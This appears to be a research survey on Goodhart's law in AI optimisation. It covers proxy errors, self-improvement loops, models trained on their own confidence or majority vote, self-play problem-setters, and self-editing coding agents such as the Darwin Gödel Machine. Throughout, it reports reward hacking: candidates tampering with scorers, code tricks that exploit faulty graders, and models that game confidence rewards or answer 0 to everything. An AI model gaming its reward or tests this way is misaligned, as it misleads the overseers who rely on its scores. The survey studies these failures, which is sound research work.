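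*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 LessWrong post, states more generally that if the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, extreme selection produces a candidate no better than average. An appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, proves this. It also shows that if the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's expected value grows without limit as selection gets stronger. An independent error, it shows, can never make the selected candidate worse than average.

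A reviewer of the post objected that independence is implausible, because a proxy's errors depend on the situation. A smile usually indicates a happy human, but not in a world full of smiling dummies. An expert who judges ordinary research proposals well might be fooled by one written to manipulate the reader.

If the errors are not independent of the candidates' quality, selecting for high scores can do worse than choosing at random. Suppose that in the table only the useless candidates had power-law errors, perhaps because only they tampered with the scorer, while the good ones had normally distributed errors. Almost every candidate scoring above 10 would then be useless.

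El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a less contrived case, in which an algorithm recommends content and users' tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The proxy underestimated this drift, but its correlation with the goal was still 0.8. Among 100,000 algorithms, the highest score on the goal was 56,539, but the algorithm with the highest proxy score got 986 on the goal.

### Errors that the next version inherits

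In a self-improvement loop, a program's successors will inherit any trick in its code, such as leaving answers blank to exploit a faulty scorer. Luck does not accumulate in this way, because a program that happened to guess five answers correctly cannot pass those guesses on.

The following toy model separates the two kinds of error:

score = skill + bias + luck

Skill is the goal. Bias is anything in the code that raises the score without adding skill, and luck changes from test to test. All three are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 for skill, 4 for bias and 4 for luck. Each round, the loop keeps the highest-scoring 10% of candidates and edits them to produce new ones. On average, the new candidates have the same skill and bias as the survivors, but the edits restore the original variances of both.

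1. The scores have a variance of 9, so their standard deviation is 3. The top 10% of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the survivors about 5.27 points above the average candidate.
2. Skill makes up one ninth of the variance and therefore contributes one ninth of this advantage, or 0.59 points. Bias and luck contribute 2.34 points each.
3. The next generation inherits the skill and the bias but not the luck. Its average score is 2.93 points higher than the previous generation's.

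After ten rounds, the average score has risen by about 29 points, with skill up 5.9 and bias up 23.4. If the bias does no harm, the loop is wasteful but still useful. But suppose each unit of bias reduces the system's true value by half a unit, for example because the tricks take up space in the program and make it less reliable. True value then changes by 0.59 − 1.17 per round, a loss of about 0.59, while the score keeps rising. In this model, the loop does harm whenever each unit of bias reduces true value by more than a quarter of a unit.

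More accurate testing would make this worse. If the designer repeated every test until luck no longer affected the scores, the loop would select more precisely for skill and bias together. Skill would rise by 0.78 per round and bias by 3.14, so true value would fall by 0.78. Re-running candidates on fresh random seeds protects only against luck. Protecting against bias requires a test on which the tricks do not raise the score.

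The model assumes an endless supply of tricks, but a real loop might run out of them, or each new one might add less. The model's variances are also invented, though the conclusion that luck disappears between rounds while bias accumulates does not depend on their values.

### What the score leaves out

A score can also mislead by omitting something that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a robot whose proxy includes only some of the features people care about. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited. They prove that if the robot settles on the state that is best for its proxy, every omitted feature will be at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to improve a feature in the proxy.

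In their example, the designers of a website that recommends content care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100. This limit represents users' limited attention. The proxy counts only advertising revenue and engagement quality. The table uses invented starting values and a minimum of 0 for each feature.

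| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare attention used up | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together because the robot is using spare attention. Once that runs out, it can raise the proxy only by taking attention away from diversity and well-being.

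Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under a technical condition, optimising the proxy can push true value below any level you choose, provided that some ignored feature can fall far enough. The philosopher Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the feature might not be able to fall that far. In Neth's example, people value happiness *x* and beauty *y* equally, so true value is *x* + *y*. Neither *x* nor *y* can be negative, and 2^*x* + 2^*y* can be at most 20. Maximising a proxy that counts only happiness brings *x* to about 4.25 and *y* to 0. If both started at 3, true value falls from 6 to 4.25, but if both started at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25. Neth also objects that the technical condition excludes any goal for which there is a limit to how bad things can get.

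Neth replaces it with a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some feature the proxy ignores is currently above its minimum, and that every achievable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present. If both hold, maximising the proxy will eventually leave things worse than they are now, though the theorem doesn't establish how soon. Without this condition, a proxy can be harmless even if it omits something important. A benchmark that tests only mathematics might be a good target for a system that can do almost nothing, which has few other abilities to lose, but it would be riskier for a system that is already good at many things.

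A proxy can also fail by rewarding something that is only a means to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a large reward *M* for reaching its goal, but then takes a long time to get back into position to reach it again. On the way, it passes through a state that is useful only for reaching the goal. If the proxy gives a reward of *M*/20 for each time step in that state, the agent earns the most by staying there. For example, if *M* is 1,000 and each round trip takes 100 time steps, reaching the goal earns an average of 10 per time step, while waiting in the intermediate state earns 50. Designers take this risk when they reward an AI for gathering information or resources because these are usually helpful.

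### Stopping before the harm begins

In many of these examples, performance on the goal improves for a while before it gets worse, so the designer could try to stop optimising before the decline. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses geometry to work out when to stop.

In a simplified version with only two dimensions, a program has 60 hours of computing time. Solving a puzzle takes two hours and memorising an answer takes one. The score counts both equally, but the goal counts only solved puzzles. A loop that follows the steepest route to a higher score adds solved puzzles and memorised answers at the same rate, and runs out of time with 20 of each. It can then raise the score only by giving up solved puzzles and memorising two answers in place of each. It ends with 60 memorised answers and no solved puzzles, which raises the score from 40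 to 60 and lowers the goal from 20 to 0.

Karwowski and colleagues represent each way of behaving as a point whose coordinates show how often the system takes each action in each situation. A reward function is then a direction. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction improves results on the goal at first. In the puzzle example, the angle is 45 degrees. Only some behaviours are possible, so the set of points has boundaries. When the path reaches a boundary, it has to turn and follow it, which may make results on the goal worse. A stronger optimiser goes further along the path and reaches more boundaries.

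They tested this in small simulated worlds, using pairs of randomly generated rewards of varying similarity. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Because the rewards were random, this figure is a poor guide to how often the same thing would happen with a carefully chosen proxy.

Their stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the goal. The system should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its initial rate. In the puzzle example, the rate drops to about 32% of its initial value when the program runs out of computing time. With θ set to 45°, the rule stops the loop at once and saves the 20 solved puzzles, because sin 45° is 0.71. If the designer wrongly believed that the angle was at most 15°, the loop would continue, because sin 15° is 0.26.

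With a correct limit, the rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of world. The rule stops optimisation as soon as performance on any goal within the allowed angle might fall, even if performance on the actual goal would have kept improving. Designers might estimate the angle from expert judgements of the system's behaviour, but this requires experts who can recognise the goal.

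### How much a designer would have to specify

A designer could instead try to make the proxy so accurate that no amount of optimisation would be dangerous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate a lower bound on the information this would take. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls too far below what a system could achieve by acting with no knowledge. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over, while a superintelligent robot that maximised a random objective could rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

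Their formula is roughly

bits needed ≥ *D* / *a*

Here *a* is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. *D* increases as the typical result of optimising a random objective gets worse compared with the safety threshold. The designer needs roughly *D* bits to identify an acceptable outcome, and must identify roughly 1/*a* such outcomes in case most turn out to be impossible.

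The formula alone does not show that the task is hopeless. If the safety threshold is 0.5, a random objective typically achieves 0.001, and *a* is one in a million, then *D* is about 4 bits and the minimum is 4 million bits. That is half a megabyte, smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by suggesting that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

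The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad would tell you nothing about the next one. People easily generalise between such cases. A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount of information required could still be enormous, and they leave more realistic generalisation to future work.

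They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can supply, optimising some proxy with some level of optimisation pressure will do better than acting with no knowledge. This requires only that some policies that look equally good in advance may turn out better than others. But the result does not identify the proxy or the right amount of pressure, and the improvement could be tiny.

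Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can find in advance the point at which optimising a proxy becomes harmful. That point depends on the tail of the error distribution, where the error is the difference between the proxy and the goal. Nobody can write the goal of a general-purpose AI as a formula, so nobody can calculate the tail. They think harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default for such systems, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on optimisation.

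The argument applies other people's theorems rather than proving a new one. Even if nobody can write a goal down, people can still recognise whether results meet it, so they can judge a sample and compare their judgements with the scores. But a sample of 1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of containing an error that occurs once in a million cases, and a strong search will look for exactly such errors. Maier and colleagues are therefore probably right that ordinary testing cannot locate the breaking point. Designers may still notice once they have passed it, though that is good enough only if the damage is reversible. In A-Evolve-Training, the sign was that the internal score kept rising while an external score stayed flat.

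### Caps, penalties and new proxies

A designer who doesn't know the breaking point can still limit how much a high score counts, for example by setting a cap, treating every candidate above it as equally good, and choosing among them at random. In the earlier table of good and useless candidates, a cap of 2 gives an 89% chance of a good candidate when errors follow a power law, compared with 51% for candidates scoring above 100. With normal errors, the same cap gives 87%, although a harder search could make success almost certain. A cap therefore protects against an unreliable proxy, but it sacrifices the most performance when the proxy is reliable. It would not help in the loop with inherited bias, where true value falls from the first round and any selection on that score does harm.

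Developers of language models often use a penalty instead. During reinforcement learning, they subtract from the reward according to how far the model's answers have moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this works well if the reward's errors have light tails. If the tails are heavy, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the original.

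For example, suppose an ordinary answer has an error above *x* with probability 1/*x*³. A model could answer normally 99% of the time and give answers with errors above a million the other 1%. Its average reward would rise by at least about 10,000 points, but its KL divergence from the original model would be only about half a bit. The penalty would be small because the model changed so few of its answers.

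Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme rewards in existing reward models, which are networks that score answers, and found results consistent with light tails. This is reassuring about those models, and it shows that researchers can sometimes investigate the tail of a particular scorer. However, Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward could be different.

Another approach is to change the proxy as the system improves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a robot can reach the best possible state if its proxy always consists of the features that currently matter most and least per unit of resources used, and the robot holds all other features constant. Neth replies that anyone able to measure every feature this well would hardly need a proxy.

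Neth suggests the more modest method of optimising the best available proxy, stopping if things get worse, and then looking for a better one. This does not guarantee the best result, or even an improvement, but it requires only that people can tell whether things are getting better or worse and that the system allows them to stop it. Telling whether things are getting worse can be difficult if the harm appears late or has other possible causes.

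Neth applies the same reasoning to tests of intelligence. When an AI passes a test and sceptics propose another, critics often accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth thinks changing the test is often reasonable, because a benchmark is only a proxy for intelligence, and an AI that passes it can reveal what the benchmark failed to measure. A self-improvement loop makes changing the test harder. The loop kept earlier versions because they did well on the old test, so the designer may have to score them again on the new one and undo edits that hundreds of later edits depend on.

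## Language models rewarded for their own confidence

A designer can avoid writing tests by using a language model's own confidence as the reward. The model gets questions but no answer key, and training makes it more likely to give the answers it was already most confident in. This reward rises as the model's output becomes more predictable, unlike the reward for an entropy-seeking agent, which rises when its observations surprise it.

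Researchers began rewarding models for their own confidence because answer keys are expensive and people may be unable to write them once models outperform experts. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) give two conditions for entropy-based rewards to work. The model must already give good solutions a reasonable probability, and it must tend to be more confident when it is correct.

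### Measuring confidence

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal:

self-certainty = average over positions of −(1/*V*) Σ log₂(*V* × *p*)

Here *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, *p* is the probability of one token, and the sum covers all of them. Negative entropy is ordinary entropy with its sign reversed, so that higher means more certain:

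negative entropy = average over positions of Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

The table gives both measures, in bits, for a single position and a vocabulary of only four tokens.

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 each | 0 | −2 |
| 0.7, and 0.1 for each of the others | 0.62 | −1.36 |
| 0.97, and 0.01 for each of the others | 2.99 | −0.24 |
| 0.9997, and 0.0001 for each of the others | 7.97 | −0.004 |

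The model writes almost the same text in the last row as in the third, but its self-certainty is more than twice as high. Self-certainty has no upper limit, unlike negative entropy, which can't rise above zero, so a model rewarded for self-certainty can always increase its reward by making unlikely tokens even less likely.

Majority vote ignores the token probabilities. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer is scored against the others:

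reward = 1 if the final answer is the most common one, otherwise 0

### One update on eight answers

Suppose the question is 7 + 5 × 2. The correct answer is 17, but adding before multiplying gives 24. The model answers eight times, and a widely used training algorithm called GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

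Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The table compares majority vote with an answer key.

| | Sampled answers | Advantage from majority vote | Advantage from answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 17, five times | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| | 24 twice, 19 once | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Majority wrong | 24, five times | +0.77 | −0.58 |
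| | 17, twice | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| | 19, once | −1.29 | −0.58 |

Majority vote is as good as an answer key when most of the answers are right, but it trains the model away from the correct answer when most are wrong. Self-certainty doesn't depend on how many answers agree, so a single wrong answer could get the highest advantage if the model wrote it with enough confidence.

### Why these rewards sharpen

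He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that repeated majority-vote updates make a model settle on the answer it originally gave most often. The argument runs as follows:

1. In each round, training maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model.
2. The ideal solution multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
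3. The reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest, so the odds of the majority answer are multiplied by e^(1/β).
4. If the majority answer stays the same, its odds keep growing and its probability approaches 1.

If e^(1/β) is 2, each round doubles the odds of the majority answer. A majority of five in eight starts with odds of 5 to 3, which become 10 to 3 after one round and 20 to 3 after two. Its probability rises from 63% to 77% to 87%, and exceeds 99.9% after ten rounds. If that answer is 24, the probability of the correct answer falls from 25% to 0.04% over the same ten rounds.

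Real training moves only part of the way towards the ideal solution in each round. He and colleagues therefore assume that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every step. The probability could still level off below 1 if the steps shrink too quickly, so that must be ruled out too. They also measure the penalty from the current model. Measuring it from the original model would stop the odds in this example at 10 to 3, although in the experiments adjusting the penalty did not prevent an eventual decline.

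He et al. extended the analysis to the other confidence rewards. They tested one based on entropy by training a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time. In 22 cases the model became more confident in its original answer, whether it was right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

### Rise and fall

On a larger scale, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open-weight model, on about 17,000 maths problems. In one run they rewarded answers that matched the model's own majority vote, and in another they rewarded answers that matched the answer key. On three sets of competition problems, the model trained on majority vote at first did as well as the one trained on the answer key, or better. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising.

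He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of sampled answers for five rewards. Performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Combining the most stable settings only postponed the collapse to about step 1,000, or roughly four passes through the data. They suggest that the limit is fundamental and better engineering won't remove it. The theorem makes this plausible, but they did most of the tuning on one small model.

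The five rewards failed in three ways:

- Self-certainty and majority vote declined slowly.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short. That probability is a product, so if every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003.
- Two rewards based on average entropy produced repetition. Ten tokens with 1 bit of entropy each average 1 bit, but adding 90 repeated tokens with 0.01 bits each brings the average down to 0.11.

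Yang and colleagues write the entropy rewards as totals instead of averages. A total would favour short answers, because an extra token can only add entropy. The choice between a total and an average can therefore determine which degenerate optimum the model finds.

### Small datasets and wrong votes

When He and colleagues trained models for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. Their explanation is that a model can become overconfident about a few dozen problems without changing its behaviour elsewhere. In support of this, the KL divergence from the original model was about half as large after training on 32 problems as after training on 512.

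This makes the method useful for test-time training, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer. On 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and stayed up. Accuracy also rose on problems from a different competition.

Training helped even when He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the majority was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the true answers, yet accuracy on both competitions had improved.

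*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a partial explanation. The model uses the same weights for every question, and each update adds up the effects of a whole batch. On Qwen3 models, with batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own vote accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in the model's output on that question. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, and the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

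Wrong votes do much damage only when they push the model in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues showed this by corrupting an answer key. When they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, the average update kept its direction. When they instead chose which 20% to flip based on answer length, the average update had a cosine of only 0.29 with the correct direction, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The cosine was negative when they flipped 31% this way.

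That doesn't fully explain the 32-problem result, where there were almost no correct votes to outweigh the wrong ones. Wilson and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that Qwen models improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness. Training may partly teach the models to present answers properly, and they can learn that just as well from a wrong vote as from a correct one.

### Collapse as a measurement

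He and colleagues also used the collapse to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary training with correct answers. They define the model collapse step as the point in majority-vote training at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the agreement between rewards based on the majority vote and rewards based on an answer key. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training. The collapse step predicted these gains better than a common alternative, which compares a model's accuracy in one attempt with its accuracy in 256. Finding the collapse step also took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training every model with an answer key.

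Three of the models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted between 112 and 195, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between these two groups. He et al. say the measure needs no correct answers. The training doesn't need them, but someone does to tell when a model has collapsed, which He et al. define as reward accuracy falling below 1%.

### Two later studies

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared self-certainty and majority vote as rewards on sets of 1,024 problems. Training with self-certainty collapsed in every setting. On maths, it collapsed after about 200 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose developers had trained it on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. Training the same model with majority vote remained stable.

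Majority vote failed on most of the others. One model trained on science questions improved for a while, then began to give the same final answer, 0, to every question. In one case it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then answered 0. It received the full reward because its answers all agreed, much as an agent rewarded for accurate prediction could succeed by staying in a dark room.

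Rahman and colleagues agree with He and colleagues that the outcome depends heavily on what a model learned beforehand. Both groups found that models fine-tuned on worked reasoning tended to do better. In one experiment by Rahman and colleagues, a Llama model benefited from majority vote only after such fine-tuning, and extra mathematical pretraining increased the benefit.

The two studies differ on self-certainty, which was among the most durable rewards in one and the quickest to fail in the other. He and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each reward, which may have helped. They compared the rewards over one pass through the data, or very roughly 250 steps, so they may have stopped before a slow decline became a collapse. The stable majority-vote run may only appear to contradict the finding that 512 problems are enough to cause collapse, because a standard run in the later study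 lasted 496 steps, and He and colleagues' most stable setting took twice as long to fail.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, tried to keep the early gains by using self-certainty more selectively. With the ordinary reward, Qwen3-1.7B's self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80, while its accuracy fell from 73% to zero. In one late answer, the model repeatedly checked a list of the divisors of 284 and left out 142 each time, although it had earlier calculated that 284/2 = 142.

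The method sorts the tokens in each answer from most to least certain and averages their certainty within each of ten windows. One answer beats another only if its average is higher in at least eight windows. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, which with eight answers means six out of seven. The method excludes very short answers, and the model learns nothing from a question if all the eligible answers earn the same reward.

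The table shows average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. The figures for self-certainty and majority vote come from the best point in training, while the figures for the selective method come from the end of training.

| Model | Before training | Self-certainty | Majority vote | Selective self-certainty | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
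| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

These are good results for a reward that uses no correct answers. On two models it even beat training with correct answers, which probably means that training had not reached its limit, since confidence can't contain more information about correctness than correctness itself.

The method slowed the decline but did not stop it. From the middle to the end of training, accuracy on the training questions fell by 4 points, compared with 44 for ordinary self-certainty. Discarding answers at random did not have this effect, so the comparisons between windows seem to matter. Lu and colleagues tested only small models on a fairly small dataset, and their test-time runs lasted 80 steps. A longer run would show whether selective feedback prevents collapse or delays it.

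### Sharpening and new ability

Sharpening can greatly improve a model's test score without allowing it to solve anything new. For example, a model might answer three questions correctly 60%, 30% and 0% of the time, and give the same wrong answer to the second question half the time. After complete sharpening, it always gives its most likely answer, so these rates become 100%, 0% and 0%. Its average accuracy rises from 30% to 33%, but it can now solve only one of the questions, whereas before it could solve two by trying repeatedly.

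A model would show new ability if it solved questions that it could not solve before, even with many attempts. An improvement in its majority answer is weaker evidence of new ability, because pure sharpening, which only makes the model give its most common answer more often, leaves the majority answer unchanged. Wilson and colleagues measured the accuracy of both single answers and the majority answer from 64 attempts on a set of 500 maths problems, after 20 steps of training.

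| Training reward | Gain in accuracy of a single answer | Gain in accuracy of the majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Answer key | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

Most of the gain from majority vote therefore came from sharpening. Sharpening also accounted for much of the gain from the answer key, but the answer key improved the majority answer nearly four times as much as majority vote did.

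The theorem would predict none of the remaining 2.6 points, because it treats every question separately. On 66 of the hardest problems, the majority answer was originally wrong. After training it was correct on 13 of these, about three times as many as chance would produce. Almost none of the test problems appeared in the training data. The most likely explanation is that training strengthens general habits. A model that multiplies before adding on most questions might learn to do so on all of them, and then get 7 + 5 × 2 right for the first time.

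This is a real improvement, but it comes from the model applying more widely a skill it already has. Majority vote penalises rare answers, which puts a correct but rarely used method at a disadvantage, whereas an answer key would reward that method the first time it worked.

### Models that set their own problems

A model that trains on its own confidence still needs questions, and another model can write them. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of one language model, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that answers them. The Solver learns from the majority vote among its own answers. The Challenger gets the most reward when the Solver is about 50% confident, and loses reward for repeating itself. Huang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B-Base gained an average of 3.81 points on general tests after three rounds.

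The Challenger earns a high reward when the Solver's answers split evenly. This favours problems at the edge of the Solver's ability, where there should be most to learn. But an ambiguous question with two equally good readings can also split the answers, and the Challenger would then be rewarded for a question that teaches the Solver nothing. An agent that seeks entropy is drawn to a fair coin in much the same way.

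*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system in which one model sets and solves programming tasks, such as predicting a program's output or working out what input produced it. A Python interpreter runs the code to check that each task is valid and to determine the correct answer. The model earns one reward for setting tasks that help it learn and another for solving them correctly. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the problem-setter uses a search engine to write questions and answers.

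| System | Problem-setter's reward favours | Source of the answers | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Problems that leave the Solver about 50% confident | Solver's majority vote | None |
| Absolute Zero | Tasks the solver can learn from | Running the code | Yes |
| Dr. Zero | Varied, difficult questions with checkable answers | Problem-setter, using search results | Partial |

The problem-setter can misread the outside evidence that search results provide. *False Frontiers* (2026) reports that in such search systems, the internal reward rose as the problem-setter and solver increasingly agreed on wrong answers. If the problem-setter writes a wrong answer, the solver learns it and repeats it on later questions from the same document, which earns the problem-setter a reward. Having the same model check each answer several times reduced the problem but did not remove it.

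Self-set problems also tend to deteriorate. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) notes that systems including R-Zero and Absolute Zero improve quickly and then become unstable, as the problem-setter drifts towards trivial or impossible tasks. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), problems can look varied while repeatedly exercising the same skills. Chen and colleagues cite a study that found that systems collapse by default unless they both control which problems enter training and tie their rewards to something real.

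An interpreter can detect a wrong answer, but not a pointless task. A problem-setter could earn reward with long, tedious programs that the solver sometimes gets wrong, even if practising on them improved nothing else. Letting the model write the tests as well would weaken the check. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) cites a finding that tests written after a program catch 14% of its faults, compared with 25% for independently written tests, because the later tests copy the program's mistakes.

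*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) tries to prevent pointless problems by adding a Guide that judges each problem's quality, and by rewarding the problem-setter only partly for difficulty. This helped training continue for much longer than in earlier work. But the Guide is the same language model in a third role, so part of the reward again depends on the model's own judgement.

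## Agents that rewrite their own code and are selected by benchmark score

The strictest evaluator anyone has proposed for a self-editing program is a mathematical proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts, one that deals with the world and one that searches for proofs about the program's own code. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only once it has proved that

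utility of making this rewrite now > utility of keeping the present code

Utility is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. A machine that keeps its present code also continues to search, so the right-hand side already includes the value of better rewrites it might find later. Suppose a rewrite is worth 5 units now, but another day's search would reduce utility by 1 unit and find a rewrite worth 8. Waiting is worth 7, so the inequality is false and the machine keeps searching.

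The proof only has to show which of the two utilities is larger, not their exact values. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install, the proof may be easy. For most changes to a real AI system, nobody knows how to construct such a proof, and a Gödel machine has to pass up every improvement it cannot prove.

The designer writes the utility function into the axioms from which every proof starts. The machine can replace this function only after proving that the replacement is better according to the old one. It does not pursue intelligence for its own sake. Schmidhuber notes that in some dull environments the best strategy is to become stupid. If the reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. A designer could instead use Legg and Hutter's intelligence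 score as the utility function, but would then have to choose a reference machine.

### Test scores in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests. Their system breeds coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the code around it, such as prompts, file-editing tools and a procedure for tackling a task. The language model stays fixed and only the surrounding code changes. The system starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. Each round goes as follows:

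1. The system picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has, but never reaches zero.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds that feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the very best agents go on to a total of 200.
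5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, which requires changes to existing Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes to their own code were sensible. For example, agents began to view and replace selected lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

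Much of the improvement carried over to other tests, so memorised answers could not explain these gains. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice as much as the original agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5%. When Zhang and colleagues ran the original agent and the one evolved on SWE-bench with a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

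The paper also tests versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot figures in this table come from a 50-task subset, which is why the full system scores 38.0% here.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

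Always editing the best agent lowered the SWE-bench score by about ten points. Two of the winning agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, and a loop that kept only improvements would have abandoned that lineage at the first drop.

### Scoring well and producing good successors

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that does better on coding tests will also be better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a coding task. The benchmark score is therefore a proxy for both programming skill and skill at making better successors.

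The table gives the assumption some support. The system did worse when the original agent made every edit, so the evolved agents were probably better editors. In the full system, 51.3% of the agents produced could also still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every edit. But this is a tendency across the population, and it can fail badly for individual agents.

Suppose agent A scores 60% and its descendants never get past 62%, while agent B scores 50% and its descendants reach 70%. Perhaps A's score depends on many special cases that every new edit disturbs, while B has a simple but reliable editing tool. A loop that always edits the highest-scoring agent will edit A and then A's descendants, and will never produce B's. More accurate testing would not help, because A really is better at the test.

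Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper first posted in October 2025, call this the "metaproductivity-performance mismatch" and try to measure it. Their own system chooses which agent to edit by the record of its whole family:

family score = tests passed by the agent and its descendants / tests they attempted

Suppose agents A and B each have three descendants, and every agent attempts 100 tests. A passes 60 and its descendants pass 59, 61 and 62, so the family's combined score is 242/400, or 60.5%. B passes 50 and its descendants pass 60, 68 and 70, which gives 248/400, or 62%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B.

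Before B had any descendants, however, its family score was just its own score, which was lower than A's. To give agents like B a chance, the system draws a random number for each agent near its family score, with a wide spread if the family has attempted few tests, and edits the agent with the highest number. If A has passed 6 tests out of 10 and B has passed 5, B gets the higher number about a third of the time. Once they have passed 60 and 50 out of 100, that falls to about 8%, so an agent with a modest score will probably never be chosen if it isn't chosen early.

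Wang and colleagues measured this mismatch in the finished family trees of three systems. For each agent, they compared the score that guided the search with the best result among the agent's descendants. One of the systems, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, is an earlier design that builds on its best agent so far. The table shows the correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. Agents with more test results count for more.

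| System and its guiding score | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent: agent's own score | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine: agent's own score | 0.285 | 0.383 |
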